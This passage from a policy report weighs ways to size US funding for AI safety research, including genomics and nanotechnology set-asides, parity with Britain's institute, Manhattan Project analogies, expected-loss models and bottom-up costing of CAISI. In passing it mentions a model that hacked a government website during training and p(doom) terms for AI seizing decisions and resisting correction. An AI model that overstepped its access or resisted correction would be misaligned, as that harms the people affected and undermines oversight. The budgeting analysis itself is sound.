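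In May 2024 four senators led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, revived the target. Their Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence "AI innovation", a wider term than research. Its priorities included transparency, explainability and security, but also chip design, repairs to NIST's buildings, election security grants and new computer systems for the office that enforces export controls. The government could have spent most of the money on worthwhile items from that list and still funded very little new research on whether AI is trustworthy.

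| Fiscal year | Commission's path | Non-defence AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1 billion (baseline) | About $1 billion |
| 2023 | $4 billion | About $3 billion |
| 2025 | $16 billion | About $3.3 billion |
| 2026 | $32 billion | About $2.2 billion requested |

The 2023 figure comes from Ambrose (2024), *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge*, and the 2025 figure from *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The 2026 figure is the President's request for AI research, excluding the Pentagon's core programmes. Spending was not far behind the target path in 2023, although Ambrose notes that only $1.8 billion of that year's total focused mainly on AI. The gap grew because the target kept doubling while spending barely changed. By 2025, spending was about a fifth of that year's target and a tenth of the final target.

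Congress had never adopted the commission's path. Two months before the commission reported, Congress had enacted the National AI Initiative Act, which envisaged about $1.4 billion in fiscal 2025 for NSF, the Energy Department and NIST together, according to Peterson's figures. Spending caps then held budgets down in 2024 and 2025. The senators hoped to avoid the caps with emergency appropriations, as Congress had done for the chip industry in 2022, but the money never came. CSIS now doubts that the target is feasible.

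SCSP (2024), a think tank that Schmidt founded after the commission closed, defends the $32 billion as a "strategic spending goal – not a strategic end". It also complains that agencies report their AI spending so inconsistently that outsiders struggle to track it. This inconsistency weakens any target defined as a total, because officials can argue about whether they have met it.

### A fixed share for ethics in genomics

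Set-asides have a better record than targets, at least in getting money spent. The model is the Human Genome Project's programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). James Watson, who ran the project at NIH, announced at a press conference in October 1988 that part of its budget would go to studying its effects on society. The share began at 3% and reached 5% in 1991.

The Energy Department, NIH's partner, had planned no such fund. In 1989 Senator Al Gore told one of its officials that a set-aside would show whether the department deserved to be "taken seriously", and the department then committed 3%. In 1993 Congress set a legal minimum of 5% for the NIH programme. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) recounts this history and gives no sign that anyone had costed the research first. The programme's director, Jean McEwen,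 later recalled that it began "almost as an afterthought", according to NHGRI (2014), the NIH institute that now runs it.

By the end of fiscal 1999 the two agencies had spent about $76 million, or under $8 million a year. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) reports a set-aside of $23.53 million in fiscal 2023, twenty years after scientists completed the Human Genome Project. Few small research programmes last that long, and the legal minimum probably helped this one survive.

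The money created an academic field. Researchers have published thousands of articles and books on subjects such as genetic privacy, testing and insurance, and the set-aside made NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics research, according to *Adapt or perish?*. One grant holder drafted a model law on genetic privacy. In 2008 Congress banned genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers. The programme had studied this problem from the start, but nobody can say how much its research contributed to the ban.

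Critics have mostly attacked the programme's lack of independence. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a planned book on genetics and behaviour. Lori Andrews, who chaired the programme's working group, resigned and accused him of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins answered that the group was not a free-standing commission and that its autonomy had limits. Later that year an outside review found the group's mandate too broad for any single body, and the remaining members left. The sociologist Troy Duster, who temporarily replaced Andrews, thought 5% was absurdly low and suggested an even split.

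Watson's motives also came into question. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as saying that the programme "kept us from being attacked". The philosopher Philip Kitcher objected that the programme studied the consequences of genetics but did little to steer the research itself. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* takes up this criticism and proposes a 5% set-aside for geoengineering, on condition that the researchers be independent.

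Other countries copied the percentage without recalculating it. The Dutch government earmarked 4% of its €189 million genomics budget in 2001, and Norwegian technology programmes have set aside 2% to 5%.

Kitcher's objection matters most for AI. A genome centre could keep sequencing the same way whatever the ethicists found, but AI trustworthiness research is useful only if it changes how developers build and test their systems. The dispute between Andrews and Collins would probably recur. If Congress reserved 5% of the $5 billion Genesis Mission for trustworthiness, the sum would be $250 million over the programme's life, and the officials promoting AI for science would control it. A separate agency such as NIST would have less reason to protect the programme from awkward findings.

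### Safety research in nanotechnology

The National Nanotechnology Initiative is a closer technical parallel, because its safety researchers studied whether the new materials were harmful. Agencies chose how much to spend on environmental, health and safety research, with no fixed share. In 2010 they spent about 5% of an estimated $1.78 billion, or $89 million, according to *Engineered Nanoparticles in Consumer Products*.

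Experts have disputed how much of that kind of spending was really for safety. In 2008 the initiative published a strategy that described 246 safety projects from 2006, worth $68 million. A National Research Council panel found serious shortcomings in the strategy, including the lack of clear goals, a plan of action or a way of judging progress. One member, the engineer Mark Wiesner, said that many of the projects did not address safety and that the portfolio "overstates the true level of effort", as Schmidt reported in *Nanotechnology-Related Environment, Health, and Safety Research* (2009). Officials replied that they had written a general strategy, not a detailed plan. One added that agencies had no specific appropriation for nanomaterial toxicity research and had to fit it into flat budgets.

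Andrew Maynard, an adviser to a project that monitored the technology, thought scientists were following their own interests instead of answering companies' and regulators' questions. Setting the budget as a percentage can't prevent this, because it determines only the total, not which projects are funded.

The agencies revised their strategy in 2011, according to *ONE Nano*, and researchers developed better ways to detect nanoparticles and gathered more data on their effects in cells and animals. But it's hard to tell whether 5% was enough. Schmidt found no case of human poisoning linked to the roughly 2,000 nanomaterials then in use or development. The materials may have been mostly harmless, or nobody may have looked closely enough yet. Rodents injected with very high doses of one kind of carbon nanotube had reacted much as they do to asbestos, and scientists were still working out how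 to test the doses people might inhale.

### Matching other countries

Advocates of a bigger CAISI often argue that the United States should at least keep up with its allies. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI Safety* (2024) compared the American institute's $10 million with the sums announced by Britain, the European Union, Canada and Singapore, and found it the smallest. The centre acknowledged that some of those sums covered several years. After annualising them, it called the American figure "middling at best", though it had to assume that the European money covered five years.

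The larger problem is deciding what to match. AISI's budget, before the October 2026 increase, is £60 million a year (about $80 million). The American economy is seven to eight times the size of Britain's, so matching the institute's share of GDP would take about $600 million a year. The Center for AI Policy also points out that the United States invests far more in AI than any other country with such an institute, so matching the ratio of safety spending to AI investment could well give a higher figure.

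A government that sets its budget by parity also adopts the other government's reasoning, whatever it was. The £60 million only maintains AISI's current operations, so an American budget that matched it would be based on a decision not to expand. Other countries can also read what AISI publishes, so a finance ministry might reasonably conclude that it can spend less because Britain spends more. Most advocates use the comparison to embarrass governments that spend almost nothing, which is a better use of it.

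### A Manhattan or Apollo project for AI

The largest figures come from matching the share of GDP that the United States devoted to the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. But people who call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI do not all want the same project or the same budget.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposes that the government compel the leading AI companies to disclose their plans in confidence and to work together on safety research. The government would build secure data centres with no internet connection, where companies would have to train and test their riskiest models. Outside scientists could study the inner workings of large models, and the government would also train models for its own use. The proposal follows the Manhattan Project in its urgency and legal authority, but not in its share of the economy. The foundation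 thinks "several billion dollars" would be enough to train models ahead of the market, a small fraction of the $120 billion a year that 0.4% of today's GDP would provide.

A government laboratory could run experiments that no company would pay for, such as training a model that performs less well but is easier to interpret. It could also train a model to be deceptive in order to study it, which the foundation considers too risky for a private firm. The government could also compel companies to give the laboratory access to unreleased models.

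The plan's weakness is that the government would build systems more powerful than companies could yet afford, and so might create the danger it wanted to study. The foundation accepts this risk because it would rather a dangerous model emerged under controlled conditions than on the open market. That is reasonable only if the controls work. The OpenAI model that hacked an Australian government website during training is a reason to doubt that they would, though the foundation's data centres would have no outside connection.

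The cost of staying ahead of AI companies has also risen since 2023, when the foundation estimated that training GPT-4 cost at most $200 million. Several billion dollars would have bought a long lead then, but Anthropic alone now spends more than that in a year. A government that wanted to stay ahead today would need something closer to the sums considered by Berg and Ho, who examine how far such a project could speed up AI. They cite a congressional commission's call in November 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The Manhattan Project comparison can therefore be used to justify funding either for making AI safer or for building it faster.

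Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo programme to the Manhattan Project as a model. They argue that a secret, military-led project would make the public suspicious of AI, just as the association with weapons made people suspicious of nuclear power, and would push China into a race that the United States might lose, while an open civilian programme would spread the benefits and earn trust. They put the cost of either project at 0.4% of GDP, or $100 billion a year now. But safety and security research is only one of the seven parts of their programme, which also include education, energy supply, data and diplomacy, and they don't say how much it would get.

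The analogy shows that a government can act quickly and overrule normal procedures when it thinks the stakes are high enough. But it is nearly useless for setting a budget, because its advocates propose sums that differ by a factor of twenty or more, and only part of the money would pay for safety research.

### Applying the rules to the same figures

The table applies each rule to either $3.3 billion of non-defence AI research or a GDP of $30 trillion. It also includes the two versions of parity.

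| Rule | Calculation | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Match Britain's institute in cash | £60 million converted | $80 million |
| Genome set-aside | 3% to 5% of $3.3 billion | $99 million to $165 million |
| Nanotechnology share | 5% of $3.3 billion | $165 million |
| Kraprayoon's reallocation | 5% to 10% of $3.3 billion | $165 million to $330 million |
| Match Britain's institute as a share of GDP | $80 million × 7.5 | $600 million |
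| Bengio and colleagues | One-third of $3.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
| The same, if Congress met the NSCAI target | One-third of $32 billion | $10.7 billion |
| Manhattan or Apollo at its peak | 0.4% of GDP | $120 billion |
| All of NASA at its peak | 0.8% of GDP | $240 billion |

Every rule gives a result far above CAISI's $11 million, but the results range from roughly $100 million to well over $100 billion.

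The same rule can give different amounts depending on how it is applied. If Congress kept funding all existing AI research and added new money for safety until safety made up a third of the enlarged total, it would need $1.65 billion instead of $1.1 billion, assuming that none of the existing research counts as safety.

### Where the method fails

Nobody has a good reason for choosing one base over another. A third of the government's core non-defence AI research in 2025 would be about $530 million, while a third of all federal AI research, including defence, would be $1.4 billion. The base can also shrink while companies build more capable models. The President's request for 2026 would have cut non-defence AI research by about a third, and a safety budget tied to it would have fallen by the same proportion. Private investment in AI, which CSIS puts at more than $109 billion in 2024, is a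 better guide to how fast the risks are growing. But a third of that would be $36 billion, more than ten times all government spending on non-defence AI research.

Some of the change in AI spending totals comes from how work is classified. Riddle describes Farren Isaacs, a genome engineer at Yale who learned in January 2026 that a federal programme supporting his work was ending. He then won funding from the Genesis Mission to design genomes with AI. His laboratory already used AI, so the label was fair. But when existing work is reclassified as AI, a percentage rule calls for more safety research even though nobody has built a riskier model.

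Agencies can relabel work to meet the percentage too. Federal spending on AI trustworthiness may already be close to 3% of non-defence AI research if one counts NIST's full $56 million for AI and a few programmes elsewhere. An agency told to reach 5% could do so by reclassifying some work on cybersecurity or data quality, without funding any new experiments. The nanotechnology panel could challenge the official total because the initiative had described its 246 projects. A rule for AI would need the same disclosure, and outside reviewers with the authority to remove projects from the total.

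The most serious problem with a percentage is that it doesn't specify what to buy. Britain's Alignment Project has £27 million for some 60 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, an average of £450,000, or about $600,000, each. At that price, $165 million would fund about 275 projects. The same money could pay for one large computing centre or testers' salaries, and any of these choices would meet the 5% rule. If an appropriator asks what would be lost at 4%, the Human Genome Project's use of 5% is not an adequate answer.

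A percentage is more useful for protecting a budget than for setting one. Once officials have worked out a sum another way, Congress could express it as a minimum share of a named programme's budget, so that safety funding grows with spending on the technology and a later director can't quietly drop it. Congress should also set a minimum in dollars, because otherwise a cut to the programme would cut the safety research too.

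## Sizing by expected loss

An expected-loss calculation bases the budget on how dangerous AI is, whereas a percentage rule gives the same budget whether AI is nearly harmless or extremely dangerous. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and a programme is worth funding if it reduces expected loss by more than it costs. The White House used this reasoning for its 2021 pandemic plan. To apply it to AI, an analyst has to put a value on lives, choose a probability that experts dispute, and estimate how much a given sum of money would lower that probability.

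### The value of a statistical life

Regulators already put a value on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for a little more safety, and it doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

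Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or infer it from their behaviour, such as the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Agencies also discount lives saved in the future. At 7% a year, the highest rate in the federal guidance, saving a life in ten years counts for about half as much as saving one today.

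### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) applies this value to the risk that AI causes human extinction. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next twenty years, eliminating it would be worth about 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a roughly 0.3% risk of death. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

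The model has one typical person, who divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and mitigation *x*, which means anything that lowers the risk. A single catastrophe may happen at the end of a period of *T* years. The person chooses *x* to make the following sum as large as possible, given that c + x = y:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming *c*, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending *x* on mitigation. *V* is the value of future life if there is no catastrophe, and β discounts *V* because it comes later. Spending more on mitigation reduces consumption now but raises the chance of enjoying *V*.

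The best choice of *x* is the point at which another dollar would do equal good in either use:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the extra satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the reduction in risk from one more dollar of mitigation, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. If *s* is the share of income that goes to mitigation, the equation becomes

s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

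The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum, at which doubling all mitigation spending would cut a 1% risk only to about 0.993%. He assumes a 1% risk and values a life at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The product, 0.01 × 1% × 180, is 1.8%. When *s* is small, s ÷ (1 − s) nearly equals *s*, so the best share is about 1.8% of GDP.

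For a full solution, Jones needs a formula that connects spending to risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

The risk without mitigation is δ₀, the fraction of it that spending could ever remove is φ, and α determines how quickly spending removes that fraction. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% over ten years and φ is one half. Jones sets α by assuming that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before.

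With these values, the best share is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This share is much higher than 1.8% because the elasticity in the full model is 0.275 instead of 0.01. The table gives Jones's results when he changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
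| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Value of life of $15 million | 20.2% |
| Catastrophe possible after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Catastrophe possible after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

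Making mitigation more effective lowers the best share from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money is needed to achieve most of the risk reduction. The other rows, except the last, leave out future generations, so the large shares don't depend on how much weight is given to people not yet born.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values, including initial risks from zero to 2%. The average share was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the proportion of runs with a zero share fell to 13%.

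Jones still concludes, in a chapter later published in a University of Chicago Press book, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school after the chapter was published, reports the same average of slightly more than 8% and the same one-third of runs with no spending. Gilson puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

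### When the model gives zero

Jones's formula gives no mitigation at all when the first dollar of it does less good than a dollar of consumption. He approximates this condition as

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, which is 0.5 in the baseline, and the period is 10 years. A typical 40-year-old has about 40 years left, so Jones reduces the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million for someone ten years older. After discounting, that is about 120 times a year's consumption. Half a percentage point of risk is removable, so willingness to pay is 0.5% of 120, or 0.6 of a year's income. The product of the three terms is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1, so the formula gives a large budget.

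If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, willingness to pay would be a fifth as large, the product would fall to 0.6, and the best budget would be zero. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would fall to 0.3. According to Jones, the cases with no spending are those where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

However, the calculation appears to contain a mistake. In the baseline, spending a whole year's GDP removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, more than three times as much, yet the formula gives spending of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or more than one and a half years' GDP in total.

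The cause is probably a mismatch of units. Jones measures mitigation as a share of ten years' income but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. Giving up 10% of income for a decade costs a full year's income, but the formula counts it as a tenth of a year's. If both were in the same units, the factor of 10 would drop out of the condition, the baseline product would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best budget would be zero. Most of the random runs would probably give zero as well.

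The same correction for a ten-year period reduces the short form's result from 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP, or about $54 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. The budget stays positive because a constant elasticity of 0.01 makes the first dollars very effective. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million removes the same proportion of the risk as raising it from $1 billion to $2 billion. The full model instead bases the effect of the first dollars on what spending a year's GDP would achieve. With the same risk and the same value of life, the best budget can therefore be zero or $54 billion a year, depending on how the economist models effectiveness. Jones has no data on effectiveness for either version.

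### The break-even calculation

An analyst can put off the problem of effectiveness by asking how effective a programme would have to be. If a catastrophe would kill everyone in the country, the necessary reduction in its probability is

cost ÷ (population × value of a statistical life)

For a $100 million programme in the United States, with 340 million people and each life valued at $10 million, this reduction is about 3 in 100 million, which would save ten lives on average.

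The table repeats the calculation for other sums. Its stricter column uses Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions of $7 million a life, a 7% discount over ten years, and a catastrophe that kills five-ninths of the population.

| One-off cost | Reduction needed, chances in 100 million | With stricter assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| $27 million (CAISI's request for fiscal 2027) | 0.8 | 4 |
| $100 million | 3 | 15 |
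| $1 billion | 29 | 150 |
| $300 billion (1% of GDP) | 8,800 | 45,000 |

This test lets people who disagree about the danger still agree on the programme. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at only 1 in 10,000 should support the $100 million if it would remove 0.03% of that danger. Officials also don't need to defend a forecast of when dangerous systems will arrive, as long as the research is ready in time.

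But nobody could measure a change of 3 in 100 million. A programme that achieved ten times as much would look the same as one that achieved nothing, so a reviewer could never show that the money had missed the standard. Almost any proposal with a plausible story about safety passes the test, including two proposals that contradict each other. An official therefore can't use the test to choose between interpretability grants and testers' salaries.

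It doesn't determine the size of a budget either. A programme that breaks even at $100 million might achieve nothing more with $200 million, and the second $100 million is justified only if it reduces the risk by a further 3 in 100 million. On Jones's baseline curve, even the first $100 million would reduce the risk by only about 1 in 100 million, so the programme would miss even this small target. The curve probably understates what early spending achieves, since the first projects in a neglected field ought to do more good than the average dollar of a year's GDP.

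Funding could also make matters worse, for example by helping companies build more capable models. A commenter on the online post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) feared that $100 billion a year might do net harm, since many people in the field already think that others' work increases the danger. Even if a project would need to reduce the risk only slightly to justify its cost, that is no reassurance when experts can't agree whether it raises or lowers the risk.

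### Starting from a list of projects

Shulman and Thornley avoid some of these difficulties by starting with specific measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that together these would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They also judge that the measures would lower the probability of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand, over that decade.

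That reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average. Valued at $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7% a year for ten years, which is well above the cost. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction. With that figure, the higher official value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

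Yet pandemic measures make up most of the total, and AI safety and governance account for only "up to $10 billion", or $1 billion a year. Jones's 1% of GDP is about 300 times as much per year, although both calculations use ordinary values of life and count only benefits to Americans. The figures differ because Shulman and Thornley ask what the available projects would cost, whereas Jones asks how much it would be worth paying to reduce the risk. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself by lowering the probability of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. But the $10 billion is a rough guess at the cost of the work, because they don't derive it from a list of AI projects.

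A second project often achieves less than the first because the chances multiply. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes a catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer laboratories could halve the first chance, and early detection could halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the overall risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in place, the other would cut it by only a quarter of a point. The same should hold for AI. If testing catches most dangerous models before release, better monitoring of agents will have less left to prevent. An analyst who estimates each project's benefit separately and adds them up will overstate the total.

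Shulman and Thornley recommend this method partly because democracies can accept it. Some advocates of preventing extinction stress the enormous number of people who might live in the future, which could justify almost any sacrifice now. Voters would reject a budget on that basis, but American agencies already use cost-benefit analysis. The law requires this analysis for major regulations but not for research appropriations, so a legislator may never have seen a research request in this form.

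### From mitigation to research

Even if Jones's figure for mitigation were correct, it could not serve as a research budget, because mitigation in his model could mean delaying a powerful system, guarding data centres or preparing for an engineered virus. His comparison with COVID-19 is based on lost economic activity, and the closest equivalent for AI would be the income a country gave up by slowing development. That comparison is very little help to an official deciding how much to spend on grants.

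In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York giving his own views, doubts that a government can set its safety budget separately from the pace of AI, because most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how fast companies develop it. He also finds it less clear what the money would buy than in a pandemic. For comparison, he puts American spending on climate change at roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, but that spending goes to much more definite things, such as wind turbines.

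The model also omits any limit on how much research a field can absorb. One per cent of GDP is about seventy times what the federal government spent on all AI research in fiscal 2025. That sum would pay for 300,000 researchers if each cost $1 million a year, including computing.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main point that society should invest much more, but asks who would pay. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Protection against extinction, however, benefits every country whoever pays, so each has a reason to let others fund it. Britain has about a fifth of the US population, so if both countries value a life equally, a $100 million programme would have to reduce the risk five times as much to break even for Britain alone as for the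 US alone. Governments that share the cost can justify projects that none of them would fund separately.

### When the probability itself is in dispute

The probability that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of control, known informally as p(doom), is far less certain than the value of life. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, collect estimates from well-known experts that run from less than 0.01% to more than 95%. They break the probability down as follows:

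p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI becomes better than people at all economically valuable work, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions. The chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start is p₃. If they don't, p₄ is the chance that they resist correction when circumstances change. If each of these is 50%, the combined chance is about 19%.

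The formula is useful for budgeting because a funder can ask which of the four chances a project would change. For example, alignment research that lowered p₃ from 50% to 40% would bring the total down from 18.75% to 17.5%. The total would fall by only 1.25 percentage points because some of the systems that start out with good goals would still go wrong later. All the inputs are guesses, so the formula can help people find where they disagree but can't show who is right.

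Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk of immediate extinction a well-meaning planner would accept in exchange for economic growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called relative risk aversion. If that number is 1 and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, a 45% risk is acceptable. At 1.5 the limit is about 0.28%, and at 2 it is about 0.001%. (The text gives the middle result as 0.0028%, but the corresponding table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

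They think values above 1 are the most realistic and conclude that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in safety research. Their calculation is more relevant to whether anyone should build such a system. A planner who faces a 5% risk and will accept at most 0.28% has reason to wait until research lowers the risk, but the calculation doesn't show what that research would cost.

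Lashkari argues that poor wording and people's trouble with small probabilities may distort surveys of AI researchers, so averaging the answers gives a false impression of precision. One alternative he mentions is to choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible probability. That favours larger safety budgets, but somebody still has to decide which probabilities are plausible.

### When to spend, and whose computing to use

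Gan takes the danger as given and asks when an AI company should do its safety research. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces every later risk, so the company should do more of this research early, while its models are still relatively weak. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% rather than 75%, shifting computing from customers to safety early lowers it to 14%.

The extra computing can also come from the company's work on more capable models. This gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models. In the baseline, if customers will receive more than 63.5% of the company's computing once the most dangerous period is over, they lose less when the extra computing is taken from them. Below that share, they lose less when it is taken from capability research. This threshold is the same whether the chance of catastrophe is 25% or 75%,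 so officials who disagree about the danger could still agree on where the computing should come from.

Gan's model has a single company and no prices, so it can't be used to size a public budget. It does support spending early, which seems to conflict with the lesson of the NIH doubling that a research budget should grow gradually. A public programme could spend early and still grow gradually by buying computing at the start and adding staff more slowly.

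### Asteroid surveys

A government has used expected losses to plan protection against a rare global disaster at least once. By 2002 NASA was well on the way to finding 90% of the asteroids more than one kilometre across that come near the Earth. According to NASA's *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing Search and Characterization of NEOs* (2017), that progress led the agency to ask a team of scientists whether it should search for smaller ones too. (NEOs are near-Earth objects.)

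NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) estimated how many asteroids of each size there were and how often they would hit the Earth, then weighed the benefits of different surveys against their costs. For example, it estimated that about 1,100 asteroids were larger than a kilometre, which implied that one would hit the Earth roughly once every half a million years.

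The team recommended finding 90% of the potentially dangerous objects down to about 140 metres across. Universe Today reported two ways of doing so. One would cost $236 million over 20 years, or about $12 million a year. The other would use a space telescope and cost $397 million over seven years, or about $57 million a year. NASA was then spending around $3.5 million a year on its search.

AI research has no equivalent of the evidence that asteroid surveys provide. Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, so a survey replaces a general probability of impact with a separate one for each object it finds. In February 2025 the estimated chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth rose to about 3%, and further observations ruled it out as a threat within weeks. Tests of AI models can reveal dangerous abilities, but researchers can't yet use them to turn a vague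 worry about extinction into a probability that others can check.

Funding came slowly despite good evidence. In 2005 Congress passed a law requiring NASA to find 90% of the objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but Chevalier notes that the project was largely unfunded at first. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began in 2015, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025. These sums are far above the 2003 estimates, partly because they pay for deflection as well as searching.

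Chevalier then reverses the break-even calculation to find the value of life this spending implies. She assumes that $3 billion permanently halved the danger. Over ten years, that would have reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by about 1.2 in 100,000. The implied value is roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses. Her figure is probably too low, because she counts an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed everyone in the country. Leaving out those smaller asteroids raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, still far below the value regulators use for road safety.

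She suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may find such small probabilities hard to judge. Lack of public support is a less likely explanation, since only 9% of Americans surveyed in 2023 thought NASA shouldn't do this work. An official who requests AI research money based on $10 million a life should expect Congress to pay as if the figure were much lower. At $0.75 million a life, a $100 million programme would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 4 in 10 million, thirteen times the reduction needed at the official value.

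## Sizing from the work, the people and the computing

Expected-loss calculations can support almost any research budget, because nobody knows how much risk a given sum removes. Bottom-up costing instead adds up the staff, computing and other resources needed for the research and tests a government wants. A legislator can check the resulting estimate line by line, but it doesn't measure the value of the work, so officials still need to justify the spending.

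### From a list of tests to a number of staff

Testing is the easiest part to cost because the work repeats. Suppose an institute expects to test 20 new models a year for five kinds of danger, such as help with cyberattacks, and each test takes six people four weeks. That comes to 100 tests and 2,400 weeks of work. At 44 working weeks a year, the institute needs about 55 testers.

This average understates the staff needed in busy periods. Testing each model occupies 30 people for four weeks, so if four companies release models in the same month, the institute needs 120 testers. If it has fewer, it can move its researchers onto testing, delay some tests or shorten them. A government that wants fast results has to pay for spare staff. AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting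 for dangers lurking in AI*.

The cost of research is harder to estimate because nobody knows how long an answer will take. An official can list the questions and give each one a team for a fixed period, as DARPA does. Ten teams of eight might work on problems such as finding backdoors or monitoring groups of agents. Another 45 people could write new tests, since a test is of little use once every model passes it. Twenty engineers could run the computers. With the 55 testers, that makes 200 technical staff.

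### What the CAISI request would buy

NIST has published a costing of this kind for the $16 million increase it wants for CAISI in fiscal 2027. (The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).)

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Pay | 3.7 |
| Benefits | 1.4 |
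| Research and development contracts | 3.0 |
| Other outside services | 2.7 |
| Equipment and its maintenance | 2.2 |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | 1.9 |
| Grants | 0.8 |
| Travel, supplies and other | 0.4 |
| **Total** | **16.1** |

The pay is for 34 posts. NIST assumes that a quarter of the salary money will go unspent in the first year while it recruits (an allowance called lapse), so it budgets for 25 full-time workers. The whole increase comes to about $640,000 per worker, and less than a third of that is pay and benefits. Multiplying salaries by headcount would therefore miss most of the cost. The posts will cost about $1.7 million more once all 34 people work a full year.

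The request has no line for computing, the cost of which is presumably spread across equipment, contracts and miscellaneous charges. The posts include two specialists in cyberattack and two physical scientists but nobody with the title of biologist, although biological threats are among the reasons for the request. NIST may plan to get biological expertise through contracts.

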